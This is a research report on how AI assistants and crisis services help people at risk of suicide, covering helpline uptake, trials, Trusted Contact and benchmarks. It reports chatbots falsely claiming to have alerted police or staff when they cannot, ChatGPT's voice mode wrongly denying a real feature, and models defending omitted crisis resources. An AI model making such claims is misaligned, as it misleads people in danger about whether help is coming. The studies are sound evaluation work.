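Most people who see a working helpline number don't use it, at least not right away. In the Netherlands, about 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the national suicide prevention helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) reports that 70% of them score above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

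Surveys of the general public are more optimistic. In Aubel, Lund and colleagues' *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (2026), 72% of Californian adults said they would be somewhat or very likely to contact 988 if they or someone they knew were in a crisis. But most were imagining the crisis, and it is easier to imagine calling for a friend than for oneself. The same article cites a 2023 national survey in which only 22% of people in serious distress said they were "very likely" to use 988 in a future crisis, compared with 26% of people who weren't distressed. At Koko, 21.8% of users in a possible crisis said they were "very likely" to use the resources on their screen.

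Koko asked the others why. They could choose more than one reason:

| Reason for not using a crisis service | Share of reluctant users |
|---|---|
| "I just want to chat" | 53% |
| Don't want the police called | 43% |
| Thoughts too intense | 31% |
| Don't trust professionals | 20% |
| Don't have a phone | 14% |

The most common reason is especially awkward for an AI assistant, because the person is already chatting with it. Someone who gives this reason may prefer that chat to talking to a stranger, and a list of phone numbers doesn't offer them what they asked for.

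Many people who aren't in crisis also fear the police will come. Ipsos' *Americans overwhelmingly support 988 Lifeline funding* (2026), a poll for the National Alliance on Mental Illness, found that 52% of American adults, and 69% of LGBTQ+ adults, worried that contacting 988 might bring law enforcement. Slightly more than half of all adults worried about a bill they couldn't pay. An assistant can address the worry about bills in one sentence by saying that 988 is free.

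Assistants need to be more careful when reassuring people about the police. According to CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?*, the organisation that runs 988 found that counsellors sent emergency services in about 2% of calls, about half of those times without the caller's consent. The figures cover nearly two million calls from 2019 to 2023, many of them before 988 replaced the longer number, and only some of the centres supplied data. They also don't show how often the responders were police rather than paramedics. But when counsellors judged that a caller was at imminent risk, they sent help without consent about a quarter of the time, much as Gould's group had found earlier. Telling someone who intends to act tonight that this almost never happens is therefore misleading, even though it is true for callers in general. An honest assistant could say that counsellors try to agree on a plan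 first and rarely send help without consent, but are more likely to do so if they believe a life is in immediate danger.

Other people decline because human help has gone badly for them before. Speaking of Suicide quotes a bereaved reader who credits ChatGPT with saving her life and calls it "better than any hotline". In the Ipsos poll, three quarters of those who had contacted 988 said they got the help they needed, up from 55% in 2023. The line seems to have improved, but someone whose only call went badly in 2023 may not know that.

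### Answering objections before the referral

Koko's list of reasons was part of a randomised trial, which is the best evidence on whether a machine can persuade someone to use a crisis service. In August and September 2017, Koko's software randomly assigned all 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app. The trial covered the 1,580 users whose posts the classifiers and human moderators flagged as a possible crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. Users in the control group then carried on with the app as usual.

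Users in the other group were also asked, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Anyone who answered "very likely" could go ahead. The rest saw a menu of common objections, and tapping one brought up two or three sentences acknowledging the worry and correcting any misconception behind it. For example, people who feared a police visit read that this happens in fewer than one in a hundred cases.

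Koko sent a follow-up survey five hours later. Among those who replied, 48.9% of the group that got the extra question said they had tried one of the services, compared with 39.8% of the control group. That is a 23% relative increase (95% confidence interval 3% to 46%), or one extra person for every eleven who went through the procedure. Among users who had said they were *not* very likely to try a service, 43% reported doing so. A first refusal is often not final, which is a reason for chatbots not to drop the subject as soon as a user says no.

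One reason for caution is that only 41% of the users answered the survey, and nobody checked whether they had contacted anyone. If none of the people who didn't reply had used a service, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%. Another is that Morris co-founded Koko. The trial also can't separate the effect of the short messages from that of the question that came before them. Only one group was asked "how likely are you?", and that alone might be enough to make some people try. Koko also left out one common objection, that the person wasn't in danger and could handle things alone, because Jaroszewski and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was a misconception.

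The Dutch helpline tried a similar approach in 2022, with less encouraging results. Van der Burgt and her team recruited 1,222 visitors who had severe suicidal thoughts and didn't say they were very likely to contact the helpline. Everyone chose a reason for holding back, most often that their problems weren't serious enough. Half then read a message written for that reason, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, and the other half read general advice. Of those who finished, 33.1% clicked through to the helpline after the tailored message and 35.7% after the general advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The tailored message did slightly increase how likely people said they were to get in touch later.

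The Dutch trial measured clicks, which are better evidence than users' own reports, so it weakens the case for the tailored messages. But about a third of each group clicked, while fewer than a tenth of the site's ordinary visitors go on to the contact page. Both groups were asked what was holding them back and ended on a page with a button for the helpline. The question and the button may have done more to prompt clicks than the wording in between. People who volunteer for a study and finish it may also be more willing to click. More than a third of the volunteers dropped out, and if none of them would have clicked, the rates fall to 20% and 24%.

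### Getting through to someone

In Aubel's survey, a subsample of 250 Californians rated the importance of ten things that might affect whether they contacted 988. They most often rated being able to speak to a counsellor immediately as very important. People who phone usually can. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, found that counsellors answered about 90% of calls in September 2025, and that the average wait had not exceeded 39 seconds in any month since the line opened in July 2022.

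Text and online chat are less dependable, and someone already typing to an assistant may well prefer them. Counsellors answered between 82% and nearly all of the texts, and between 70% and 99% of the chats, depending on the month. The average wait for a text ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes, which is a long time for someone coming from a chatbot that replies instantly. Some unanswered contacts are people who changed their minds while waiting, and GAO's figures leave out anyone who gave up before choosing a service from the opening menu.

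Most contacts go first to a local centre. If it doesn't pick up a call within two minutes, or a text or chat within five, the contact passes to a national backup centre, so the low local answer rates in some places look worse than they are. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that centres in the District of Columbia answered only 62% of the district's calls in May 2026, but other centres could still take the rest. The Spanish-language service has no such backup, so its callers can wait indefinitely. About three quarters of centres reported staff shortages in a 2025 survey, and demand is still rising.

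### After the conversation

Most people who reach a counsellor say it helped, which fits the trials and call studies described earlier. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) describes a government survey of 437 callers, two thirds of whom had made a plan with the counsellor for handling future suicidal thoughts.

Far less is known about what happens next. Pew notes that call centres lack data on what support callers later receive and how they fare. One weak point is the link to local services. According to GAO, backup centres know little about the clinics and mobile crisis teams near a caller, and they answered 58% of texts and chats between July 2022 and September 2025. Local centres have taken over a growing share since. Fear of hospital can also keep people from seeking further care, even after a good call. Jaroszewski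 and colleagues cite a study by Gould's group in which about 40% of suicidal callers gave this fear as a reason.

### Trusted Contact

All the tools described so far leave it to the person in crisis to contact someone. Claude's banner doesn't alert anyone, and Anthropic says that it sends no conversations to helplines or Koko and that they learn nothing about the user. ThroughLine's directory lists helplines, but the person has to contact them.

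In May 2026 OpenAI launched a ChatGPT feature that can alert a person the user has chosen (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). In the settings, an adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. If OpenAI's monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, aiming to do so within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets an email, text message or in-app notification.

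Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT adds 'Trusted Contacts' for an extra layer of safety* reproduces a sample of the short notice. It gives the user's name, says that they discussed suicide in a worrying way, and asks the contact to reach out. It includes no part of the conversation. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

| Tool | What the user gets | Who else is alerted |
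|---|---|---|
| Claude's crisis banner | Local helplines and a link to a safety plan | No helpline and no personal contact |
| ThroughLine's directory | Helplines to call, text or message | Nobody, unless the user gets in touch |
| Koko's safety plan | A guided, anonymous plan | Nobody |
| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | A warning that the contact may hear about it, and suggested opening lines | OpenAI's reviewers, then the contact if the reviewers agree |

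Trusted Contact removes the need to decide to call, the step where most people drop out, but only for those who set it up beforehand. Few people may know the feature exists. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), reporter Rhitu Chatterjee found that she, her editor and several other users had never seen a prompt about it, and a colleague who opened a new account didn't see one either. When she asked ChatGPT's voice mode about the feature, it suggested that she was thinking of another app, then corrected itself when pressed. OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

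The psychologist Ursula Whiteside tried the set-up and found it simple, though she thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset. People in her organisation's support groups, many of whom had survived suicide attempts, had told her they wanted something like it, but they already knew how much another person could help. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people who feel like a burden may be reluctant to nominate anyone.

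Even when everything works, an hour is too long for someone in immediate danger. The contact may also be asleep or not know what to say, though the notice links to advice on how to talk about it. OpenAI presents the feature as an addition to crisis lines and emergency services.

### Claims that help is on its way

A chatbot may also claim to have alerted someone when it has no way to do so. The user might then stop looking for help and wait for a visit or call that won't come.

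*Protective Capacity Hallucination* (Lee, 2026) measured how often models say they are taking, or offer to take, actions they can't perform. Eight models each played an assistant in a setting such as a water park, bar, library or aeroplane, with no tools for contacting anyone. A character described an injury or a dispute and asked for help, or several characters argued about it in front of the assistant. Lee's team ran 13,600 sessions and counted every such reply, including both "I'll call the police" and "do you want me to call the staff?"

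In many of the scenes with several speakers, most models made such claims in nearly every session. They usually made fewer when only one person asked for help, but not always. When a visitor complained of an injury from a fight over a poolside spot, the tested versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok made false claims in 57% to 100% of sessions.

None of the scenes involved suicide, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a suicidal user would get a false promise. The closest comparison is probably partner violence, for which developers also give their models specific safety training. When one person described a violent argument with a partner, none of the eight models made a false claim in 100 sessions each, and all usually gave a crisis line. Lee argues that this is because training has given models a set response for such situations but not for a quarrel at a water park. False claims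 were more common when both partners spoke. Gemini made them in 40% of sessions in one version of the scene and Gemma in 40% of sessions in another, although the paper's summary describes the rates as minimal.

If Lee is right, a chatbot should seldom make a false promise when a user plainly discloses suicidal thoughts, but it might in an unusual conversation. Instructions stating what the assistant can and can't do would probably help, and they matter more now that some products can notify someone. ChatGPT's voice mode made the opposite mistake when it told NPR's reporter that she must mean another app. Because chatbots can make both mistakes, users can't rely on them to say whether anyone has been notified.

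### A thousand users

Suppose 1,000 people in the United States write to an assistant while at risk of suicide, and the assistant gives them only a crisis line. The table shows what happens to them at each step of the handoff.

| Step | Rate | Where the rate comes from | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system notices | 64% | Measured: Koko's classifiers, 2017 | 640 |
| It shows a contact that works | 95% | Invented | 608 |
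| The person tries it | 16% to 40% | Measured: Koko's control group | 98 to 242 |
| Someone answers | 90% | Measured: calls to 988, September 2025 | 88 to 218 |
| The person gets the help they needed | 75% | Measured: Ipsos poll, 2026 | 66 to 163 |
| Care continues afterwards | 50% | Invented | 33 to 82 |

The lower figure for people who try the contact is right if nobody who ignored Koko's survey had used a service, and the higher figure is right if they had used one as often as those who replied. The true figure is probably in between.

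By far the most people drop out when deciding whether to try the number. Of the 608 who see a working number, 366 to 510 never try it. Starting from the lower figures, if 988 answered every call, the number of people who got the help they needed would rise only from 66 to about 74. If the assistant addressed people's objections first and did as well as Koko, it would rise to about 84, though the Dutch result is a reason to expect less. Raising detection to 90%, which current models may already manage when people are explicit, would bring it to about 93.

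Multiplying the rates assumes that the steps are independent, and they may well not be. People who only hint at suicidal thoughts may also be the least willing to call. If so, better detection would help less than calculated. The table also leaves out anyone who closed the chat and called a friend instead.

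## What happened to people who sought help from chatbots

Many people who see a crisis number and don't call it go on talking to the chatbot. It is hard to say whether that helps them. Several randomised trials have tested chatbots for depression and anxiety, but the best-known trials excluded many or all people at risk of suicide. Evidence about users in a crisis comes from small surveys, one company's records and personal stories.

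### Trials for depression and anxiety

In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. They gave their chatbot, Therabot, to 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put 104 others on a waiting list. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that after four weeks depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points among Therabot users and 2.6 points among those on the waiting list. The scale runs from 0 to 27, and a fall of five points or more counts as a meaningful improvement.

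After eight weeks, average depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points among people using the chatbot and 4.2 points among those still waiting for it. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% average reduction in symptoms for people with depression, but the waiting group improved by about half as much. Jacobson compared the benefit to that of ordinary outpatient therapy, which the trial didn't include. One of the scale's nine questions asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself, but the total score can fall without that answer changing.

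A larger trial did include human therapists. Anat Shoshani of Reichman University in Israel randomly assigned 995 distressed students to twelve weeks of Kai (a chatbot in a messaging app), weekly group therapy or a waiting list. According to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Kai reduced anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy and 2.15 points more than the waiting list, so group therapy did no better for anxiety than waiting. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), shows that each psychologist had 20 students in a group, which is a limited form of human help. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai.

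*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026) reports that students who felt a stronger bond with Kai improved more. The bond may have helped, or people who are getting better may think more kindly of whatever they are using. Shoshani had also predicted in the registration that Kai's users would become less inclined to seek traditional therapy. Reichman University's announcement, *Therapy at your fingertips*, doesn't mention whether they did. For someone at risk of suicide, a change in willingness to seek therapy could matter more than the anxiety score.

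Smaller trials have been less encouraging. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* tested the Wysa app with patients waiting for talking therapy on the British health service. Depression scores changed by about 2.6 points with or without the app, and 30 of the 76 patients dropped out of the follow-up. Kuta and colleagues (2026) found slightly better results for depression and anxiety with an AI therapist, but the differences could have been chance. A review of reviews, *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, cites a pooled analysis in which chatbots reduced depression by 0.61 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, but did little for anxiety or well-being.

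All of these products were built for mental health, and a general-purpose assistant may do worse. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot with 45 students, compared a general-purpose chatbot with a web page and with a chatbot based on dialectical behaviour therapy, which Marsha Linehan developed for suicidal patients. Students kept up with the specialised chatbot in 71% of weeks, the web page in 53% and the general-purpose chatbot in 42%. These differences are only suggestive, because each group had about 15 students.

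### Who could not take part

Researchers had good reasons to leave suicidal people out of the first trials of an unproven treatment. The table shows whom four studies excluded for suicide risk and what human oversight they had. Its sources are ISRCTN, Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression Anxiety and Eating Disorders*, a trial listing on the website Syfrah, and *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which followed 299 users of the chatbot Ash without a comparison group.

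| Chatbot | Who could not join | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | People in treatment for active suicidality | Staff checked every reply after Therabot had sent it |
| Kai | People with active suicidal ideation or in a psychiatric crisis | A team on call day and night, which the system alerted to signs of risk |
| Ash | People with active suicidal thoughts | Clinicians checked that the automatic safeguards had worked |
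| A chatbot like ChatGPT, alongside therapy (registered trial) | Anyone who had ever been in hospital for suicidality | Each participant already has a therapist |

Therabot's rule seems to have allowed in people who had suicidal thoughts but weren't in treatment for them. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts. Staff also corrected Therabot 13 times, for instance when it gave medical advice. When Therabot detected suicidal thoughts, it showed a button for calling 911 or a crisis line. Any suicidal participant therefore got something close to a combined policy, with staff reading the conversations. Heinz said at the time that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

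### Fifty-three people who turned to AI in a crisis

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of people who turned to AI during a crisis. The researchers recruited 53 American adults through the website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America, and asked each to describe one memorable occasion when they had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. About two thirds had used ChatGPT. The study defined a crisis broadly, as distress that overwhelms a person's usual ways of coping, and only four participants described active suicidal ideation at the time.

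A third said they had feared being judged by the people they might have told. Almost as many had no professional or friend available at the time, including some who had a regular therapist. About a quarter didn't want to burden anyone, and one of them wanted to talk to "something that doesn't have to hold a burden". People who confide in software can avoid feeling like a burden, but they don't test their belief that they are one, because nobody gets the chance to say they were glad to be asked.

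Their trouble often involved the person they would normally have called. Four in ten respondents had turned to AI after a painful event in a relationship, such as a family fight, a partner's infidelity or a father's death. One respondent's only support was the boyfriend they had fallen out with. An assistant that tells such a user to call someone they trust may be sending them back to the person who caused the crisis.

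Most wanted to vent or to get advice, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation. Afterwards, 60% took what the researchers count as a positive step:

| What people did afterwards | Share |
|---|---|
| Used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested | 22% |
| Sought professional care | 20% |
| Talked to a friend, relative or other peer | 18% |
| Went to sleep | 16% |
| Contacted a helpline | 0% |

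About 20 of the 53 people went from the chatbot to another person. One called the AI a "life-saving bridge" that had got them through the night until they could phone their therapist. This is some evidence against the fear that a chatbot that keeps talking to people necessarily keeps them from turning to others. But the researchers had no transcripts and no comparison group, and someone with a regular therapist might well have phoned in the morning anyway.

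None of the 53 reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept suggesting one. One respondent grew frustrated because it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and then went to bed. In Koko's trial, by contrast, about 40% of the control group members who answered the survey said they had tried a crisis service. But Koko asked about crisis services directly and within hours, while Ajmani's respondents told their own stories from memory. More than half of Ajmani's respondents had never tried a helpline in their lives, and most weren't suicidal. With a sample this small, a true rate of 5% could also produce no calls.

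Ajmani and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should prepare people to take a next step, such as phoning a friend. That is a sensible reading of what the participants described, but they were readers of a mental health charity's newsletter who volunteered to write about their experience with AI, so they were probably more willing than most people to seek help and more pleased with AI.

### An audit of 20,000 conversations

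Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash, has studied far more users but in much less depth. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to let researchers use their data. Four of the six authors work for the company.

An AI model checked every conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the researchers followed up 800 conversations that it flagged. Ash's separate detection system, which shows the user a banner with crisis resources, had already caught 456. Psychologists read the rest and found real signs of risk in 80. In 77 of those, Ash had given crisis resources in the conversation itself. The other three involved self-harm, not suicide.

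Stamatis and colleagues say the three misses found in 20,000 conversations are a lower bound, because no psychologist read the conversations that the AI model didn't select. The December batch had no misses, but it was also checked less thoroughly. In September, psychologists saw a conversation if the AI model had flagged it in at least one of four readings, while in December the model had to flag it in at least three.

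The audit measured whether users saw crisis resources, but nobody tracked what users did with them. In one of the three conversations the audit counted as failures, Ash talked a user through an urge to self-harm without giving a crisis number. The user later left a comment, the first they had ever written, saying that the urge had gone away and that Ash had helped them a great deal.

Hull's study of Ash measured symptoms and found that depression fell substantially over ten weeks, but the researchers classed 57% of the users as not responding. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the others would have recovered anyway.

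### Early reports from users

The claim that chatbots prevent suicides became widely known through a survey that Bethanie Maples and colleagues published in 2024. Of the 1,006 students surveyed, all Replika users, 30 (3%) said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. According to Speaking of Suicide, the participants volunteered this in answer to other questions, so the researchers hadn't suggested it to them. But the researchers also didn't ask the other 976 whether they had been suicidal and found that Replika didn't help or made things worse.

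In the same year, Steven Siddals and colleagues published interviews with 19 people who had used chatbots such as ChatGPT for their mental health. Many described the chatbots as a safe place to talk, and some said their relationships had improved. Some also felt rejected when a safety feature interrupted with a scripted reply, an early sign of the problem that Ajmani's frustrated respondent described.

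Later surveys, which were larger or more varied, also found mostly favourable results. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) cites a RAND study in which 13.1% of young people had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and 92.7% of those had found it somewhat or very helpful. Freedenthal cites another survey of almost 250 people with a mental health diagnosis who had confided in a general-purpose chatbot. Two thirds said it had improved their mental health, and 2.9% said it had not. These surveys covered mental health in general. Nobody seems to have followed up Maples' result by tracking suicidal users over time to see how many attempted suicide.

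### Why stories of rescue can't settle the question

Freedenthal describes an anonymous essay by a software engineer who credits ChatGPT with saving her life. Her suicidal thoughts were so intense that she set an alarm for every three minutes and tried only to survive until the next one. She eventually showed ChatGPT her suicide note. It told her that the note was full of lies and argued against her reasons for dying one by one, using things she had told it in earlier conversations.

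Crisis counsellors generally avoid arguing like that, but it seems to have worked for her, perhaps because ChatGPT used details about her life that a stranger on a crisis line wouldn't have known. Or she may have been ready to hear it from anyone, since she had shown the note to something that could reply.

A collection of such stories leaves out people who died after confiding in a chatbot, as Sophie Rottenberg did. It is also likely to miss people who got a useless reply and closed the app, since they have little reason to write about it. A few disappointed users do speak up. One commenter on Freedenthal's article, whose wife had left and whose relatives had responded by calling the police, tried Gemini and got only "the awful hotline".

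Suicidal crises also often pass without any help. In a 2017 study, Evan Kleiman and colleagues asked people at high risk about their suicidal thoughts several times a day and found that the intensity often changed sharply within a few hours. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, so many will feel better a few hours later whatever help they sought, and they will give that help some of the credit.

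Suppose that, in a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who confide in a chatbot during a crisis, 20 would attempt suicide in the following month if the chatbot had no effect. If it prevents five attempts, 985 people would not attempt suicide that month. If it provokes five, that number falls to 975. Hundreds of people could sincerely thank the chatbot in either case, so readers could not tell from their accounts whether it had prevented or provoked attempts.

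Freedenthal counted 11 suicides publicly linked to chatbot use between March 2023 and December 2025. So many people use chatbots that some would have died by suicide whatever the chatbot said. A transcript can show that a reply was dangerous, but researchers would have to compare groups of users to learn whether one kind of reply leads to fewer suicide attempts than another.

### The missing trial

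Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of how chatbots reply to suicidal people in *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, and called for research on what happens to those people afterwards. A trial could answer this report's question directly by randomly assigning adults who disclose suicidal thoughts to one of two versions of the same assistant. Both versions would give the same working local contact and refuse harmful requests, but only one would also draw out the person's reasons for living and help with a safety plan.

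The researchers would then ask both groups about suicidal thoughts and attempts for at least six months, and about whether they had contacted anyone, including friends and family. They would also need hospital and death records, because the people who stop answering surveys may be the ones who came to harm.

The trial would have to be large. If 3% of the route-only group attempted suicide within six months and the combined reply cut that to 2% (both rates are invented), the researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 41% answered the follow-up, as at Koko, they would need to start with about 18,600 people in total. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 18,600 such users write to ChatGPT in under three hours, though most would decline to take part.

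Consent is a harder problem than numbers, because a person in crisis is poorly placed to decide whether to join an experiment. Researchers could ask users in advance, when they sign up or change their settings, but the people who agree may be unusually organised or trusting. Skipping consent would be worse. When Koko's co-founder Morris disclosed in 2023 that the service had used AI to help write supportive messages to about 4,000 people, critics objected that the recipients hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment.

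Researchers would also have to monitor conversations and step in when someone said they were about to attempt suicide, as Therabot's staff did. The trial would then compare two replies given with staff ready to intervene, a protection ordinary users don't have. If Motto's letters helped because somebody kept in touch, regular follow-up questions from a research team might also help both groups, which could make any difference between the replies harder to detect.

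Some clinicians would object to either version, because they believe that replies that only refer people to a human abandon them, or that a chatbot shouldn't discuss suicide with them at all. Random assignment is fair only if informed people don't know which version is better, and that seems to be true so far for people who aren't in immediate danger. Companies already give millions of users one kind of reply or the other, depending on which app they open, and publish almost nothing about what happens to them. A trial that an independent board could stop early would expose people to little that they don't already face. A company could also randomise the order in which users get a new policy, much as Gould's group did with training for crisis centres.

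Researchers have begun to test simpler tools with suicidal people. ReachMD's *Chat-based Crisis Response Planning Shows Promise for Preventing Teen Suicide* (2026) describes a pilot led by Ohio State University in which adolescents with suicidal thoughts made a crisis plan in short, structured chat sessions.

A trial at Northwestern University comes closer to the missing comparison. Syfrah (2026) lists it as planned for April 2026 to January 2027, under Jonah Meyerhoff, who is also an author of the Ash audit. It is for Americans aged 18 to 24 who have had suicidal thoughts in the past two weeks. For four weeks, one group gets daily interactive text messages that help them write and use a safety plan, including their reasons for living, while the other gets messages that only refer them to crisis services. The interactive messages follow a branching script and don't come from an AI assistant.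 The trial excludes anyone who has a plan and intends to act on it. With 60 places, it is large enough to show whether a larger trial is feasible, but probably not which messages prevent more attempts.

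## How well current models support and refer in tests

Until someone runs a trial like that, researchers learn how assistants treat people in crisis mainly through tests in which a clinician or software plays the user. Clinicians or other AI models then grade the replies. Nobody is at risk, and researchers can send the same messages to dozens of models and compare the results.

Many earlier tests checked whether a chatbot would answer a dangerous question. In the 2025 RAND study mentioned earlier, Ryan McBain and colleagues had 13 clinicians rank 30 questions about suicide by how risky a direct answer would be, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the least risky questions and never the riskiest, but they didn't reliably distinguish the levels in between. A study like this can show that a chatbot withholds dangerous information,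 but not much about how well it treats the person asking, since a chatbot could pass by refusing every risky question and offering nothing else.

### Scoring a reply in DistressBench

In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tried to grade the help itself. They work, or worked, at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, on subjects from loneliness and grief to suicide planning and the aftermath of an attempt. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others.

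Each conversation has its own list of criteria, about ten on average, for what a good reply should do or avoid. An AI model drafted most of the lists from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria, added 1,731 more, and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20. Three AI judges read the assistant's last reply and decide by majority whether it meets each criterion. The score for the reply is

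S = Σ wᵢℓᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't. In other words, the score is the share of the available weight that the reply earns. A model's overall score is its average across all the conversations, with three attempts at each.

The three replies to the person with the sister show how this works. The criteria and weights below are invented.

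| Criterion | Weight | Route-only | Active engagement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises possible suicidal thoughts | 16 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is warm without agreeing that others would be better off | 12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the 988 number | 18 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suggests a way to contact the sister | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| Offers a step to ease the distress now | 10 | No | No | No |
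| Says that it isn't a clinician | 4 | No | No | No |
| Suggests nothing harmful | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Weight earned, out of 80** | | 28 (35%) | 38 (47.5%) | 66 (82.5%) |

The combined reply scores highest by a wide margin, but only because the list gives credit for both support and referral. A clinician who thought chatbots should never discuss suicide would write a different list, and the reply that only refers the user to a human might score highest on it. So a benchmark like this can measure how closely models follow a combined policy, but not whether that policy is right.

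### What the models left out

Rein and colleagues tested 25 models. The median model had a weighted score of 71.4%, and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. The clinicians prepared reference answers that scored 98.7%, but they could see the criteria and the AI models couldn't. Their score shows that a single reply can meet nearly all the criteria, but not how a counsellor would score in a live chat.

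The leading model scored well partly because its replies were long. Its typical reply was 747 words, against 320 for the typical model, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, the model fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since including a crisis line or a safety plan makes a reply longer. But someone struggling to get through the night may not read 747 words, and the score doesn't account for that.

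The criteria fall into seven groups, and the models did much better on some than on others:

| What the criteria ask for | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| No shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Nothing harmful | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Steps to reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
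| Saying it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The last row matters least, though it looks alarming. The drafting model automatically put a disclaimer in every list, and the clinicians cut the weight of these criteria to about 5% of the total. The low score for steps to reduce distress is more worrying, because helping someone calm down is a large part of a crisis counsellor's job. Models often wrote a warm, harmless reply that gave the person nothing to do next.

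In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one criterion about resources. A reply could miss one of these criteria and still refer the user to help. The combined reply above, for example, would have counted as a miss without the offer to text the sister, even though it gives the 988 number.

Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the misses. The assistant had encouraged the user to contact some human source of help in 94.5% of them, and had named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. It had suggested no human source of help in the other 5.5%. If the sample is typical, this happened in about 2 of every 100 conversations where the assistant had recognised the crisis. Some of the referrals it did make did not fit the danger, such as a general suggestion to find support when the clinician wanted a specific service.

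Counting only the last reply also makes the result look worse. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, the assistant had mentioned a route to help earlier but left it out of its final reply. That may not be a failure if the user has just agreed to ring a friend, but a user who has grown more desperate probably needs the number again.

Rein and colleagues also tested whether models leave things out because they can't distinguish good replies from poor ones. They showed each of 22 models pairs of replies, one the model had written and one that met a criterion its own reply had missed. When given the criterion, the models could usually identify the reply that met it, but they usually chose their own when asked only which message was better to send. For missed resource steps, 39.4% of the models' explanations included a defense of the omission.

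Part of this was style, because models were more willing to prefer another AI model's reply than a clinician's. But models and clinicians may also disagree about care. An extra referral can come across as pushing someone away, as some of the users described earlier complained. Training may also have taught models to favour replies that please people. Rein and colleagues don't try to settle whether the clinicians or the models are right.

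The models did no better when the danger was greater. They averaged 70.0% when the user was planning an attempt or self-harm and 71.9% when the user was acting on it, about the same as when the user was only thinking about it. They also scored almost the same for under-18s as for adults, but this is weak evidence that they support both groups equally well, because the criteria for teenagers didn't require the different resources a minor might need.

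### Newer models and longer conversations

The AI research lab Transluce published a larger evaluation in August 2026, which is better suited to showing change over time. It tested 77 model versions from eight developers, released between May 2024 and July 2026, in more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users. Every version spoke with the same simulated users, so differences in the results come from the models rather than the users. AI judges looked for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. About half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the others are more exploratory.

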